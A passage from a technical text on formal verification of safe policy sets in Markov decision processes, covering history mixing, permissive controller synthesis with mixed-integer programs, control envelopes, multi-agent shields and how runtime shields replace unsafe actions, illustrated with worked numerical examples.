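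A link can also be a shared probability. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to take each action with the same probability in both. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov chains with shared unknown probabilities, which can represent such agents. In its running example, the probability of reaching the bad state is p(1 − p)q, where p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and q is between 0.6 and 0.7. The factors p and 1 − p belong to different states. The true maximum is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.175, which is below the limit of 0.2. If the two states can use different values of p, the first factor can be 0.6 while the second is 0.7, and the bound rises to 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294, which is above the limit.

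One remedy is to split the range of p and bound each part separately. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound is 0.4 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.196, which passes. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.252, so this part must be split again. The whole proof takes at least six calculations. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues avoid most of this work by merging the two linked steps into one step with probability p(1 − p). This product is at most 0.25, so a single calculation gives 0.25 · 0.7 = 0.175. Merging steps let them analyse in seconds some models with up to 100 parameters that the older method could not handle.

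Without links, a verifier can check in polynomial time a chain whose probabilities lie in intervals, but shared parameters make the general problem as hard as showing that a polynomial in several variables has no real root. Many methods therefore accept the looser bound. Research on uncertain transition probabilities calls statewise sets "rectangular". Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* how this property makes it possible to adapt the classical fixed-point algorithms and compute optimal policies efficiently.

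### When the agent can switch between policies

The statewise closure overstates the risk if the agent picks one permitted policy and follows it for the whole run. If the agent can switch policies during the run, the closure's larger value may be correct.

Heck and colleagues define an intermediate case in their work on shields. A policy belongs to the *history mixing* of a set if some member of the set could also have produced each history the policy can produce, though the member may differ from one history to another. A history here records the states, the actions and the distributions from which the agent drew its actions. For deterministic policies, the states and actions are enough.

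In the two-step example, mixing the three listed policies adds nothing dangerous. A run with two risky actions matches none of them, so the policy that takes both risks is not in the history mixing. In the two-branch example, three policies take the risk on at most one side. A run that takes the risk on one side matches the policy that is risky only on that side. The policy that takes the risk on both sides therefore belongs to the history mixing of these three, although it always ends in the bad state.

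| Worst case over | Two-step example (threshold 0.2) | Two-branch example (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| the three listed policies | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| their history mixing | 0.19 | 1 |
| their statewise closure | 0.271 | 1 |

Which row is exact depends on when the agent commits to a policy. If it commits before the run starts, even by choosing at random, the first row is exact. The second row is exact if the agent can delay its choice, provided its past actions are still consistent with some policy in the set. For example, a dispatcher might wait to see whether the run goes left or right and then hand control to one of the three approved policies. Every run would be consistent with an approved policy, but the system would always end in the bad state.

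The third row applies if the agent can switch policies at every step, regardless of what it did before. In the two-step example, it could start with the policy that takes the first risk and then switch to the one that takes the second. When the listed policies are memoryless, free switching lets the agent combine their choices in any way, so the statewise closure describes its behaviour exactly. The true worst case is then 0.271, and a verifier who reports 0.19 because each policy passed on its own gives an optimistic estimate.

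History mixing also limits what a monitor can enforce. A *shield* takes the history and the agent's next choice as input, and can replace that choice. Suppose a shield never interferes with any of the listed policies. When a policy in their history mixing makes a choice after a given history, some listed policy makes the same choice after the same history. The shield's input is the same in both cases, so it does not interfere with the mixed policy either. In the two-branch example, any shield that never interferes with the three safe policies must also allow the policy that always ends in the bad state.

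A verifier can compute the worst case over the history mixing by tracking which listed policies still match the run. In the two-step example, a risky first action leaves only the policy that is careful in the second state, so the remaining risk is 0.1. A careful first action leaves two policies, one of which takes the second risk, so the remaining risk is 0.19. The value at the start is max(0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1, 0.19) = 0.19. In the two-branch example, moving left or right rules out no policies, so both risky actions remain available and the value is 1. The number of possible groups of surviving policies can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

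### Short lists and large families

If the agent commits to one policy from a short list, the simplest exact method is to check each policy separately and take the highest result. For a memoryless policy, each check requires solving a linear system with one equation per state.

A list of policies can become very long when it comes from a compact description, such as "all policies that react only to what the robot can see". *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) studies families of Markov chains of this kind and proves that deciding whether at least one member meets a given bound is NP-complete.

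There are two exact ways to compute the worst case. The first checks the policies in the set one by one. The second builds a single large MDP in which the agent's first action selects a policy and every later state includes that choice. The agent cannot switch policies, so the ordinary maximum over this MDP is the exact worst case. For the two-branch example, this MDP has one copy of the original states for each of the three policies, and its maximum is 0.5. The MDP grows in proportion to the number of policies, so this approach is impractical for large sets.

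Češka and colleagues therefore drop the record of the selected member and merge the copies. The merged model is much smaller, but it lets the agent switch members in the middle of a run, so the maximum is a conservative bound. If this bound is at most ν, every member is safe. If it is higher, the algorithm checks whether the policy that attains it follows a single member throughout. If so, that member is unsafe. Otherwise the algorithm splits the family in two and solves each part separately.

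In the two-step example, the merged model gives 0.271, from a policy that takes both risks and so matches no single policy on the list. We can split the list by the first action. One part contains only the policy that takes the first risk and then acts carefully, and the other contains the two policies that start carefully. Each part has a worst case of 0.19, which is below the 0.2 limit, and this proves that all three policies are safe. The procedure always ends, because splitting can continue only until each part contains a single policy.

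The time this saves varies a lot. One benchmark measures the expected time to reach the goal in a maze with 1,048,576 possible controllers. Checking the controllers one by one took about 28,000 seconds, or nearly eight hours, and checking the single large MDP did not finish within the 12-hour limit. The merged model had only 203 states, and the splitting algorithm used it to determine in 114 seconds which controllers had an expected time of at most 20. In another benchmark, a protocol with 576 variants, the merged model was about four times as large as an average member. There the splitting algorithm took 333 seconds for one threshold, compared with 55 seconds for checking the variants one by one. Thresholds close to the best or worst member usually need fewer splits, which helps a verifier whose safety threshold is close to the true worst case.

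Splitting works because the family is finite. According to Češka and colleagues, if agents see only part of the state but can remember their whole history, successive bounds on the maximum may never converge to the true value.

### Adding memory to the state

Some links concern only what has already happened during the run. For these, the verifier can add the relevant history to the state. The permitted set is then statewise on the larger model, so the standard method is exact again.

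For the rule "at most one risky action", the extra information is the number d of risky actions the agent may still take. The risky action is available only if d is at least 1, and taking it lowers d by one. In the second state of the two-step example, the worst case is 0.1 if d = 0 and 0.19 if d = 1. In the first state, d is 1. Acting carefully leaves d at 1 and gives 0.19, while taking the risky action lowers d to 0 and gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. The worst case is therefore 0.19, the correct value. A limit of D risky actions multiplies the number of states by D + 1, which adds little computation when D is small.

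The same counter gives a different result in the two-branch example. Each run visits only one side, so the agent always arrives with its full allowance. The counter therefore permits the risky action on both sides, and the worst case is 1. This is correct if the rule limits the number of risky actions per run. If the rule instead allows the policy to be risky on only one side, 1 is a conservative bound and the exact value is 0.5. No memory of a run can enforce this second rule, because each run visits only one side.

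Mannor and colleagues draw the same distinction for uncertain environments. They assume that the environment usually follows its expected probabilities and deviates at most D times. In their *adaptive* model, the deviations can depend on how the run unfolds. If a run can go to either of two states and D is 1, the environment may deviate in whichever state the run reaches. They solve the finite-horizon version by backward induction with a counter, in time proportional to D. In the *non-adaptive* model, the deviating states are fixed in advance. For this model, they prove it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy guarantees a given reward against the worst deviations.

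Finding the worst policy is also hard when a rule limits the number of states in which the policy may be risky. An example is a network of n points, each with at least one neighbour, where every run starts at a random point. The risky action always leads to the bad state. The careful action ends the run safely with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The policy may be risky at no more than k points. From a careful point, the probability of reaching the bad state is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if all the neighbours are risky. The overall probability can therefore reach (k + 0.5(n − k))/n only if there are k points that together touch every connection in the network. Deciding whether such points exist is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-complete.

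A verifier also needs to justify the limit D. Mannor and colleagues derive such a limit from the assumption that each state deviates independently with a small probability. For 100 states that each deviate with probability 1%, their formula gives a limit of five deviating states, which holds with probability at least 99%. A verifier who applied this argument to an agent's mistakes would have to add the remaining 1% to the computed risk. Independence would also be hard to defend for a trained agent, because a single flaw in training can affect its behaviour in many states.

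### Excluding conflicting choices

Another exact way to describe the safe policies is to list the combinations of choices that make a policy unsafe. For deterministic memoryless policies, a *conflict set* is a set of choices that makes any policy containing all of them unsafe. It is *minimal* if, for each choice in the set, some safe policy makes all the others. In the two-step example, the only minimal conflict set contains the two risky actions. In the example with actions a, b, c and d, it contains just a and c.

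A deterministic memoryless policy is safe exactly when it contains no minimal conflict set. If the policy is unsafe, the set of all its choices is a conflict set, and removing unnecessary choices one at a time leaves a minimal one. A verifier with a complete list of minimal conflict sets can therefore test any permitted set without error by checking whether some permitted policy contains one of them.

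The list of minimal conflict sets can be very long. Junges and colleagues prove this with a chain of n states, where n is even, followed by a bad state. In each state of the chain, action b always moves the agent one step closer to the bad state. Action a does so with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run safely. A policy that chooses b in k of the n states reaches the bad state with probability 0.5^(n − k). They set the threshold at 0.5^(n/2 + 1), so a policy is unsafe exactly when it chooses b in at least n/2 states. Every selection of n/2 states is then a minimal conflict set. There are always at least 2^(n/2) such sets, with six for n = 4 and 184,756 for n = 20.

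The safe policies in this chain can nevertheless be described briefly as those that choose b at most n/2 − 1 times. A counter can enforce this rule because all the states lie on the same path. For n = 20, the counter can take ten values, so the enlarged model has about 200 states. Listing the conflict sets is a poor way to represent this problem because there are so many of them, but a different exact method can still take little computation.

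### Limits on expected counts

Sometimes the verifier knows an average, such as how many risky actions the agent takes per run or how often it completes its task. This *side constraint* links all the states in which the agent can take those actions. If the constraint is linear, a linear program can find the exact worst case.

The variables of this program are *expected visit counts*. For each state s that is not final and each action a, let y(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes a in s. The agent has to leave each state as often as it enters it, so

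Σ_a y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ_s′ Σ_a′ y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s),

where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. If a run ends when it reaches a bad state, the probability of disaster is the expected number of moves into bad states, Σ_s Σ_a y(s, a) · P(s, a, bad). Both formulas are linear in y. The side constraint adds one more linear inequality, and the program maximises the probability of disaster.

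In the two-step example, let r₁ and r₂ be the expected numbers of risky actions in the first and second states, and let N = r₁ + r₂. Each risky action leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, so the two decisions contribute 0.1N to the risk. The agent reaches the last step with probability 1 − 0.1N, and that step again leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. The total is

0.1N + 0.1 · (1 − 0.1N) = 0.1 + 0.09N.

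If N is at most 1, the worst case is 0.19, which passes at a threshold of 0.2. Any limit on N up to about 1.11 would also pass. Without a side constraint, N can be as high as 1.9, because an agent that takes the first risk survives to take the second with probability 0.9. The formula then gives 0.271, as before.

A limit on the average is weaker than a limit on each run. The solution r₁ = r₂ = 0.5 satisfies N = 1, and dividing each count by the total number of visits to its state gives a policy. The agent visits the first state once, so it takes the risk there with probability 0.5. It visits the second state 0.95 times on average, so it takes the risk there with probability 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Some runs under this policy contain two risky actions, but its overall risk is still 0.19 because only the average matters in this example.

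*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses this linear program to decide whether one policy can reach several sets of final states, each with a given minimum probability. The paper proves that if a history-dependent policy can meet these requirements, a memoryless randomised policy can too. The program therefore covers agents with unlimited memory, and it can be solved in polynomial time. In models with loops, an agent could stay in some states forever, which would make the visit counts infinite. The paper avoids this by first removing the states from which no target is reachable and then showing that policies that never approach a target can be ignored.

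One of their examples shows how information about performance can lower a bound on risk. An agent has three actions. The first causes a disaster with probability 0.6 and never completes the agent's task. The second completes the task with probability 0.8 and never causes a disaster. The third leads to each outcome with probability 0.5. Without further knowledge, the worst-case risk of disaster is 0.6. If the agent is known to complete its task with probability at least 0.65, the worst policy chooses the second and third actions with equal probability, and the risk falls to 0.25. This bound relies on the agent's true success rate in use. A rate measured in a limited number of tests would need a margin for sampling error, and the agent would have to behave the same way after the tests.

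A verifier who is unsure about the right limit might want the worst case for every possible limit. In the two-step example, this is the straight line 0.1 + 0.09N until N reaches 1.9. Etessami and colleagues show that in larger models, the curve describing the trade-off between two probabilities can have too many corners for any algorithm to list in polynomial time. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

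The linear program assumes that the agent can randomise. This assumption does not affect the worst case for statewise sets defined by allowed actions, but it can when there is a side constraint. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example takes at most 0.3 risky actions per run on average. The linear program gives a worst case of 0.3, which the agent can reach by taking the risk with probability 0.3 on each side. A deterministic policy that takes the risk on either side averages at least 0.5 risky actions, so the only deterministic policy within the limit never takes the risk. For an agent that never randomises, the worst case is therefore 0, and 0.3 is a conservative bound. Finding exact answers for such agents can be much harder. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* examines constraints that compare the probabilities of different events. Checking these constraints over all policies often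 takes polynomial time, but for several kinds of equality constraint it becomes strongly NP-hard when the policies must be deterministic and memoryless.

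## Constructing a permitted set in which every policy is safe

In the two-step example, an operator who wants to keep the risk at or below 0.2 must forbid at least one of the two risky actions, but can choose which. The simplest sound rule forbids everything except a single safe policy. That leaves the agent no alternative if an action becomes unavailable at runtime or uses more resources than expected. A designer therefore wants a multi-strategy that is sound but forbids as little as possible. Dräger and colleagues call this problem *permissive controller synthesis*.

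### Penalties for forbidden actions

The designer first assigns a penalty ψ(s, a) of at least 0 to each action a in each state s. A multi-strategy incurs this penalty if it forbids a in s, so actions the agent is likely to need get high penalties. The *local penalty* of a state is the sum of the penalties of the actions forbidden there. If the multi-strategy draws its set of allowed actions at random, the local penalty is the average of this sum over the draws.

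The *static penalty* of a multi-strategy is the sum of the local penalties over all states. The *dynamic penalty* is the highest expected total that any compliant policy and environment strategy can produce when each visit to a state adds its local penalty. If every penalty in the two-branch example is 1, forbidding the risky action on the left has a static penalty of 1 but a dynamic penalty of 0.5, because only half of the runs go left. In models with loops, the dynamic penalty can be infinite because a run may keep returning to a state where an action is forbidden.

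The aim is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest penalty. Penalties only rank multi-strategies, so a penalty of 3 has no meaning on its own.

### A program with one switch per action

The linear program for V_θ takes the allowed actions as given. To let a solver choose them, Dräger and colleagues add a variable y(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it forbids it. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest can be fractions. They write it for expected rewards. For a safety threshold ν and static penalties, it minimises

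Σ_s Σ_a (1 − y(s, a)) · ψ(s, a)

subject to

- p_s0 ≤ ν for the initial state
- Σ_a y(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s
- p_s = 1 for bad states and 0 ≤ p_s ≤ 1 for all others
- p_s ≥ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · p_s′ − (1 − y(s, a)) for every other state s and every action a.

If y(s, a) is 1, the last line is the familiar inequality that makes p_s an upper bound on the risk. If y(s, a) is 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the inequality holds automatically and the action places no constraint on p_s. In a game, y(s, a) is fixed at 1 for all of the environment's actions.

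For the two-step example, let y₁ and y₂ be the switches for the risky actions in the first and second states, each with a penalty of 1. The careful actions can stay allowed, since they never raise the worst case. The last step gives p₃ ≥ 0.1, and the other constraints are

- p₂ ≥ p₃ and p₂ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9p₃ − (1 − y₂)
- p₁ ≥ p₂ and p₁ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9p₂ − (1 − y₁)
- p₁ ≤ 0.2.

There are four ways to set the switches.

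| y₁ | y₂ | Smallest possible p₂ | Smallest possible p₁ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.271 (too high) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |

Two multi-strategies achieve the lowest penalty, which is 1. Dräger and colleagues break ties using the expected reward from the initial state, but doing the same with risk would not help here because both multi-strategies have a risk of 0.19. The designer can break the tie by changing the penalties. For instance, if the risky action is more useful in the second state, raising the penalty for forbidding it there to 2 makes forbidding it in the first state the only best choice.

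The switches must be whole numbers. If they could be fractions, the solver would set y₁ to 0.929 and y₂ to 1. The constraint on p₁ would then be p₁ ≥ 0.271 − 0.071 = 0.2, and the penalty would be only 0.071. No multi-strategy corresponds to this solution. Forbidding the first risk in 7.1% of runs would lower the worst case only from 0.271 to about 0.265.

A requirement such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9999" needs extra variables because the program must compute lower bounds on success. Without them, a loop like the one in the idle state could lead the solver to assign a positive success probability to an agent that never reaches the goal. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by making every state with a positive value point to successors that lie closer to a reward. A safety threshold avoids the problem because it needs only upper bounds on the risk.

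### Why the best rule is hard to find

Checking a deterministic multi-strategy takes polynomial time, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues prove this using the Knapsack problem, which asks for a selection of items with enough total value and a low enough total weight. For example, suppose a run starts in one of n equally likely states, and in state i the agent can act safely or take a risky action that leads to the bad state with probability v_i. Forbidding the risky action in state i incurs a penalty of w_i and lowers the worst-case probability of reaching the bad state by v_i/n. The designer must lower this probability enough while keeping the total penalty low enough, which is a Knapsack problem with values v_i and weights w_i.

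Deciding whether a given penalty is achievable is also in NP for deterministic multi-strategies, because a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. For randomised multi-strategies, the known upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Randomised multi-strategies can achieve lower penalties than deterministic ones. Dräger and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent chooses once between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns nothing. The expected reward must be at least 0.5, and forbidding the worthless action has a penalty of 1. A deterministic rule has to forbid that action, because otherwise the agent could earn 0, so it incurs the full penalty. A rule that tosses a coin to decide which single action to allow guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 with an expected penalty of 0.5.

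The same thing happens in the two-step example. Suppose the rule forbids the risky action with probability q in each of the first two states, using a fresh draw each time. The worst agent takes every risk it can, so it survives each decision with probability 0.9 + 0.1q, and its overall risk is 1 − 0.9 · (0.9 + 0.1q)². This equals 0.2 when q is about 0.428, which gives a penalty of about 0.856, compared with 1 for the best deterministic rule. Using different probabilities in the two states does no better, because for a fixed total penalty the product of the two survival probabilities is largest when they are equal.

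The exact value of q is 20√2/3 − 9, which is irrational even though every number in the model is a simple fraction. Square roots also make the general problem difficult. Dräger and colleagues show that an algorithm for finding randomised multi-strategies could also be used to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number, a problem whose exact complexity was a long-standing open question at the time.

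Sometimes no randomised rule is best. Suppose an agent can wait or leave, and is required to leave eventually. Forbidding "wait" with any positive probability on each visit is enough, because at some point leaving will be the agent's only option. The static penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, but it cannot be 0, because an agent that is always allowed to wait might never leave.

The mixed-integer program cannot handle unknown probabilities of this kind, because it would have to multiply them by unknown risks or rewards. Dräger and colleagues approximate the best randomised rule by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. In the two-step example with M = 100, the best rule of this type forbids each risk with probability 0.43 and has a penalty of 0.86. They prove that a large enough M brings the penalty as close to the optimum as desired. They also prove that each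 state needs at most two sets of allowed actions, which keeps the enlarged model manageable.

### Solving larger models

Dräger and colleagues added their method to PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, and tested it on six kinds of system. The table gives the times needed to find one policy that meets the requirement and to find the best deterministic multi-strategy, using Gurobi, the faster overall of their two solvers.

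| System | States | One policy (seconds) | Best multi-strategy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| decisions in a sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| an investor in a hostile market | 21,593 | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| services on cloud machines | 34,953 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| household energy use | 62,245 | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

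Solving time depends on the number of actions available to the controller as well as the number of states, because each action adds a switch. The investor model has less than a quarter as many states as the largest model but takes over 50 times as long. Solvers find better multi-strategies as they run, so a designer short of time can stop early and use one that is sound but may forbid more than necessary.

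In the energy model, households are supposed to delay some consumption at busy times, but a selfish household may not. The multi-strategy limits the probability that a household ignores the delay. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the smallest static penalty from 52 to 186. In the cloud model, which uses dynamic penalties, the best penalty is only 0.01, so the agent loses options only on unlikely runs.

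The other solver, CPLEX, sometimes reported a multi-strategy as optimal when a better one existed. Such an error leaves the agent with less freedom than it could have had, but does not make the multi-strategy unsound. An exact certificate for the finished multi-strategy guards against numerical errors that would make it unsound.

Randomised rules helped in most of the models, but the larger programs often hit the five-minute time limit. For the sensor network, the best deterministic penalty was 2. The randomised method found a penalty of 0.38 with M = 100 but 1.9 with M = 200. Every multiple of 1/100 is also a multiple of 1/200, so the finer grid cannot have a worse optimum, and the solver had not found it in time.

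### Learning the cheapest safe policy

A designer may know the transition probabilities but not the costs. A robot might learn how much fuel a surface takes only by driving on it, and it has to stay safe while it finds out. Junges and colleagues handle this by letting the robot learn inside a sound permitted set. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. A solver finds a sound multi-strategy that excludes the best policy from each earlier round.
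2. The robot explores within this multi-strategy and uses *reinforcement learning*, which improves a policy by trial and error, to find the cheapest compliant policy.
3. The program computes the lowest cost that any policy, safe or unsafe, could achieve given what the robot has learned. It uses known lower bounds for costs that the robot has not yet observed.
4. The loop stops if the best safe policy is cheap enough, if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3, or if the solver finds no further sound multi-strategy.

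For step 1, Junges and colleagues use essentially the same constraints as the mixed-integer program but give them to a solver for logical formulas, which can add a new constraint without restarting. To exclude a policy, they require the next multi-strategy to forbid that policy's action in at least one state.

Suppose each risky action in the two-step example saves fuel, and the second saves more than the first. The solver might begin with the multi-strategy that forbids the second risk, and the robot then learns to take the first. The next multi-strategy must exclude this policy, so it might forbid the first risk instead, and the robot then learns to take the second, which uses less fuel. The loop continues because this policy still uses more fuel than the lower bound, which comes from the unsafe policy that takes both risks. The only safe policy left takes neither risk, and the program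 can reject it without a trial because the robot already knows how much fuel it uses. No sound multi-strategy is left, so the policy that takes the second risk is the best safe one.

The number of deterministic memoryless policies is finite, so the loop must end. Unless it is stopped early, it finds the safe deterministic memoryless policy with the lowest cost, though a randomised policy could have a lower cost. The robot stays within the safety threshold throughout, even if it changes its policy during a run. But the threshold applies to each run separately, so with a threshold of 0.1, a hundred training runs could include ten collisions on average.

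Junges and colleagues tested a prototype on small models. In the room with the wandering janitor, which has 625 states, the first multi-strategy took 813 seconds to compute and contained the safe policy with the lowest cost, 88.6. The lower bound was only 84, so it did not prove that this policy was optimal. For a machine that must follow a straight line, the first round took 41 seconds and put the optimal cost between 715.4 and 717.1.

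The third model was harder. An explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without contacting its controller, but communication uses a lot of energy. In an 823-state version, the best known cost fell from 113.3 to 57.3 in three rounds, close to the optimum of 54.5. The lower bound stayed at 0.3 because it ignores safety, and an unsafe policy that never communicates has a very low cost. Junges and colleagues suggest using multi-objective model checking to compute a more useful lower bound that takes safety into account.

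### What counts as maximal

The prototype adds actions until it cannot add another without breaking the threshold, rather than searching for the lowest possible penalty. Its result is therefore maximal by *set inclusion*, which is a weaker property than allowing the largest number of actions. Suppose the second state of the two-step example has three risky actions instead of one, each as dangerous as the original. The designer can then allow either the risky action in the first state or all three in the second. Both multi-strategies are maximal by inclusion because no action can be added to either, but the first forbids three actions and the second forbids only one.

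A permitted set that is maximal by inclusion is also much easier to find. A designer can start with one safe policy, try adding each remaining action once, and keep it if the worst case stays within the threshold. An action that fails never needs retesting, because allowing more actions can't reduce the risk. This takes one linear program per action, whereas minimising the penalty is NP-hard, but the resulting set depends on the order in which the designer tries the actions.

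Counting allowed actions can overstate how permissive a multi-strategy is, as Junges and colleagues noticed in their experiments. A multi-strategy can forbid the only action that leads into a large area and allow every action inside it, and those actions all count even though the agent can never reach them. Junges and colleagues conclude that a measure of permissiveness should count only reachable states, but steering the solver towards such solutions slowed it down drastically. Dynamic penalties ignore unreachable states but can still favour closing off the area, because this incurs one penalty while several restrictions inside might incur many.

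If the threshold is 0, these difficulties disappear. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses the classical result that a single most permissive rule then exists, which allows every action that some safe rule allows. A state is secure if some policy can avoid the bad states forever from there. The rule allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes are secure. However the agent combines such actions, it stays in secure states, so there are no small risks to add up. In the two-step example, where the threshold is 0.2, allowing every action that some safe rule allows would permit both risks.

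### Control envelopes

A program with one switch per state and action cannot describe a train, whose position and speed vary continuously. Engineers can instead write the permitted set as a formula, called a *control envelope*, and prove that every controller within it is safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train at position x with speed v that must stop before a point e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

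x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 2, the train needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at once and 261.5 metres if it accelerates first, so it must brake if only 230 metres are left.

The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and remains true whatever the controller does within the envelope. Here the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time. The engineer has to show that the invariant implies safety, that every permitted action preserves it, and that at least one permitted action is always available. This method doesn't require a computer to search through the states, but someone has to find the invariant, and one that is too strict would give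 a safe envelope that forbids more than necessary.

An envelope based on pessimistic assumptions about brakes or slopes can make a train very slow. Feng and colleagues therefore put bounds on the unknown quantities into the formula and tighten them as measurements come in, so the envelope grows during operation. Noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound, so each update uses up part of a total error probability ε, and the updates stop when ε is used up. If the physical model and the assumptions about noise are correct, any controller within the envelope stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The software must choose which measurements to combine without access to their values. Otherwise, it could select favourable ones and make the bounds tighter than the measurements justify.

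In one experiment, an aircraft learned to avoid another that might or might not be cooperating. Without an envelope, it reached unsafe states an average of 987 times during training and 25 times in testing. With the adaptive envelope, it never reached an unsafe state, and its average score was 6.6, compared with 6.7 without an envelope. With an envelope that did not learn from measurements, the aircraft was just as safe but scored only 4.5.

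### A separate set for each agent

When several agents share an environment, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt and colleagues construct a separate permitted set for each agent, based only on what that agent can observe. Their safety requirement is absolute, so they can consider only which outcomes are possible and ignore their probabilities.

Their main example is a line of cars in which each must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Considered alone, a car with another behind it has no safe set of actions, because it cannot stop that car from hitting it, and a damaged car comes to a standstill and can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

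Brorholt and colleagues solve this by assuming, for each car, that the one behind will not hit it. They number the cars from back to front and compute the permitted sets in that order, so each car's set relies only on guarantees already established for the cars behind it. This is a form of *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The order matters because if two agents' guarantees each held only when the other agent was safe, both agents could be unsafe without violating either guarantee. Once the sets are computed, the cars do not need to communicate.

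For three cars, computing one joint set was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum distance was cut to 50 metres, the joint set took 78 minutes to compute and the separate sets took 3 seconds. At the full distance, a set for one car took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it were used for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

Giving each agent its own permitted set can forbid joint behaviour that would be safe if the agents coordinated. The second example from Brorholt and colleagues is a chemical plant with ten storage units, of which only the last two must never run empty. To make the local guarantees work, they require that none of the ten ever run empty, which rules out some safe ways of operating the plant. They chose these guarantees by hand and leave finding them automatically to future work.

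## How shields treat unsafe actions

Most agents will not keep to a permitted set unless something makes them. A shield enforces the set at runtime by checking the agent's choices against a model of the environment, and it requires no knowledge of how the agent works.

### Before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* works out which actions are acceptable in the current state and gives the agent that list to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it with a different one if it is not acceptable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed both for agents that learn by trial and error.

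In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93. At 95 litres, a pre-shield would leave "open" off the list of allowed actions, while a post-shield would let the agent propose "open" but keep the valve closed.

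The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs an agent that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Several popular learning algorithms have versions that can, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). A post-shield also works with a trained agent that nobody can modify.

Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. The pre-shield that matches a given post-shield allows exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. To convert a pre-shield into a post-shield, the designer must also specify what replaces a forbidden choice.

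### What replaces an unsafe choice

The simplest replacement for an unsafe action is a fixed fallback for each state, which the designer chooses in advance from the safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several ranked actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe one and uses its own fallback only if all of them are unsafe.

A single fallback action may not be enough for a moving vehicle, which might need several seconds of braking and steering to reach safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes one solution, which is to keep a backup plan. Before executing a proposed action, the shield searches for a sequence of further actions that would bring the vehicle to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill at the side of the road. If the search succeeds, the action goes ahead and the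 shield stores the sequence. If the search fails, the vehicle follows the sequence stored at the previous step.

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the shield can execute the closest safe value. If the agent proposes 14 degrees and the limit is 10, the shield executes 10. This *projection* stays close to the agent's proposal, but it turns every proposal beyond the limit into the limit itself, so a learning agent tries the limit far more often than the values inside it.

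If the agent randomises, the shield can set the probabilities of the unsafe actions to 0 and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Each safe action a then has probability

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s),

where the sum runs over the safe actions b. This is *renormalisation*. The formula fails if the agent gives all the safe actions probability 0, in which case Heck and colleagues choose uniformly among them.

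These rules can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.5, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.2, and going left is unsafe.

| Replacement for "left" | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|
| always "straight" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a random safe action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| renormalisation | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Renormalisation gives the same result as letting the agent draw again until it picks a safe action, so it preserves the agent's relative preferences among the remaining actions.

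### When no action is safe enough

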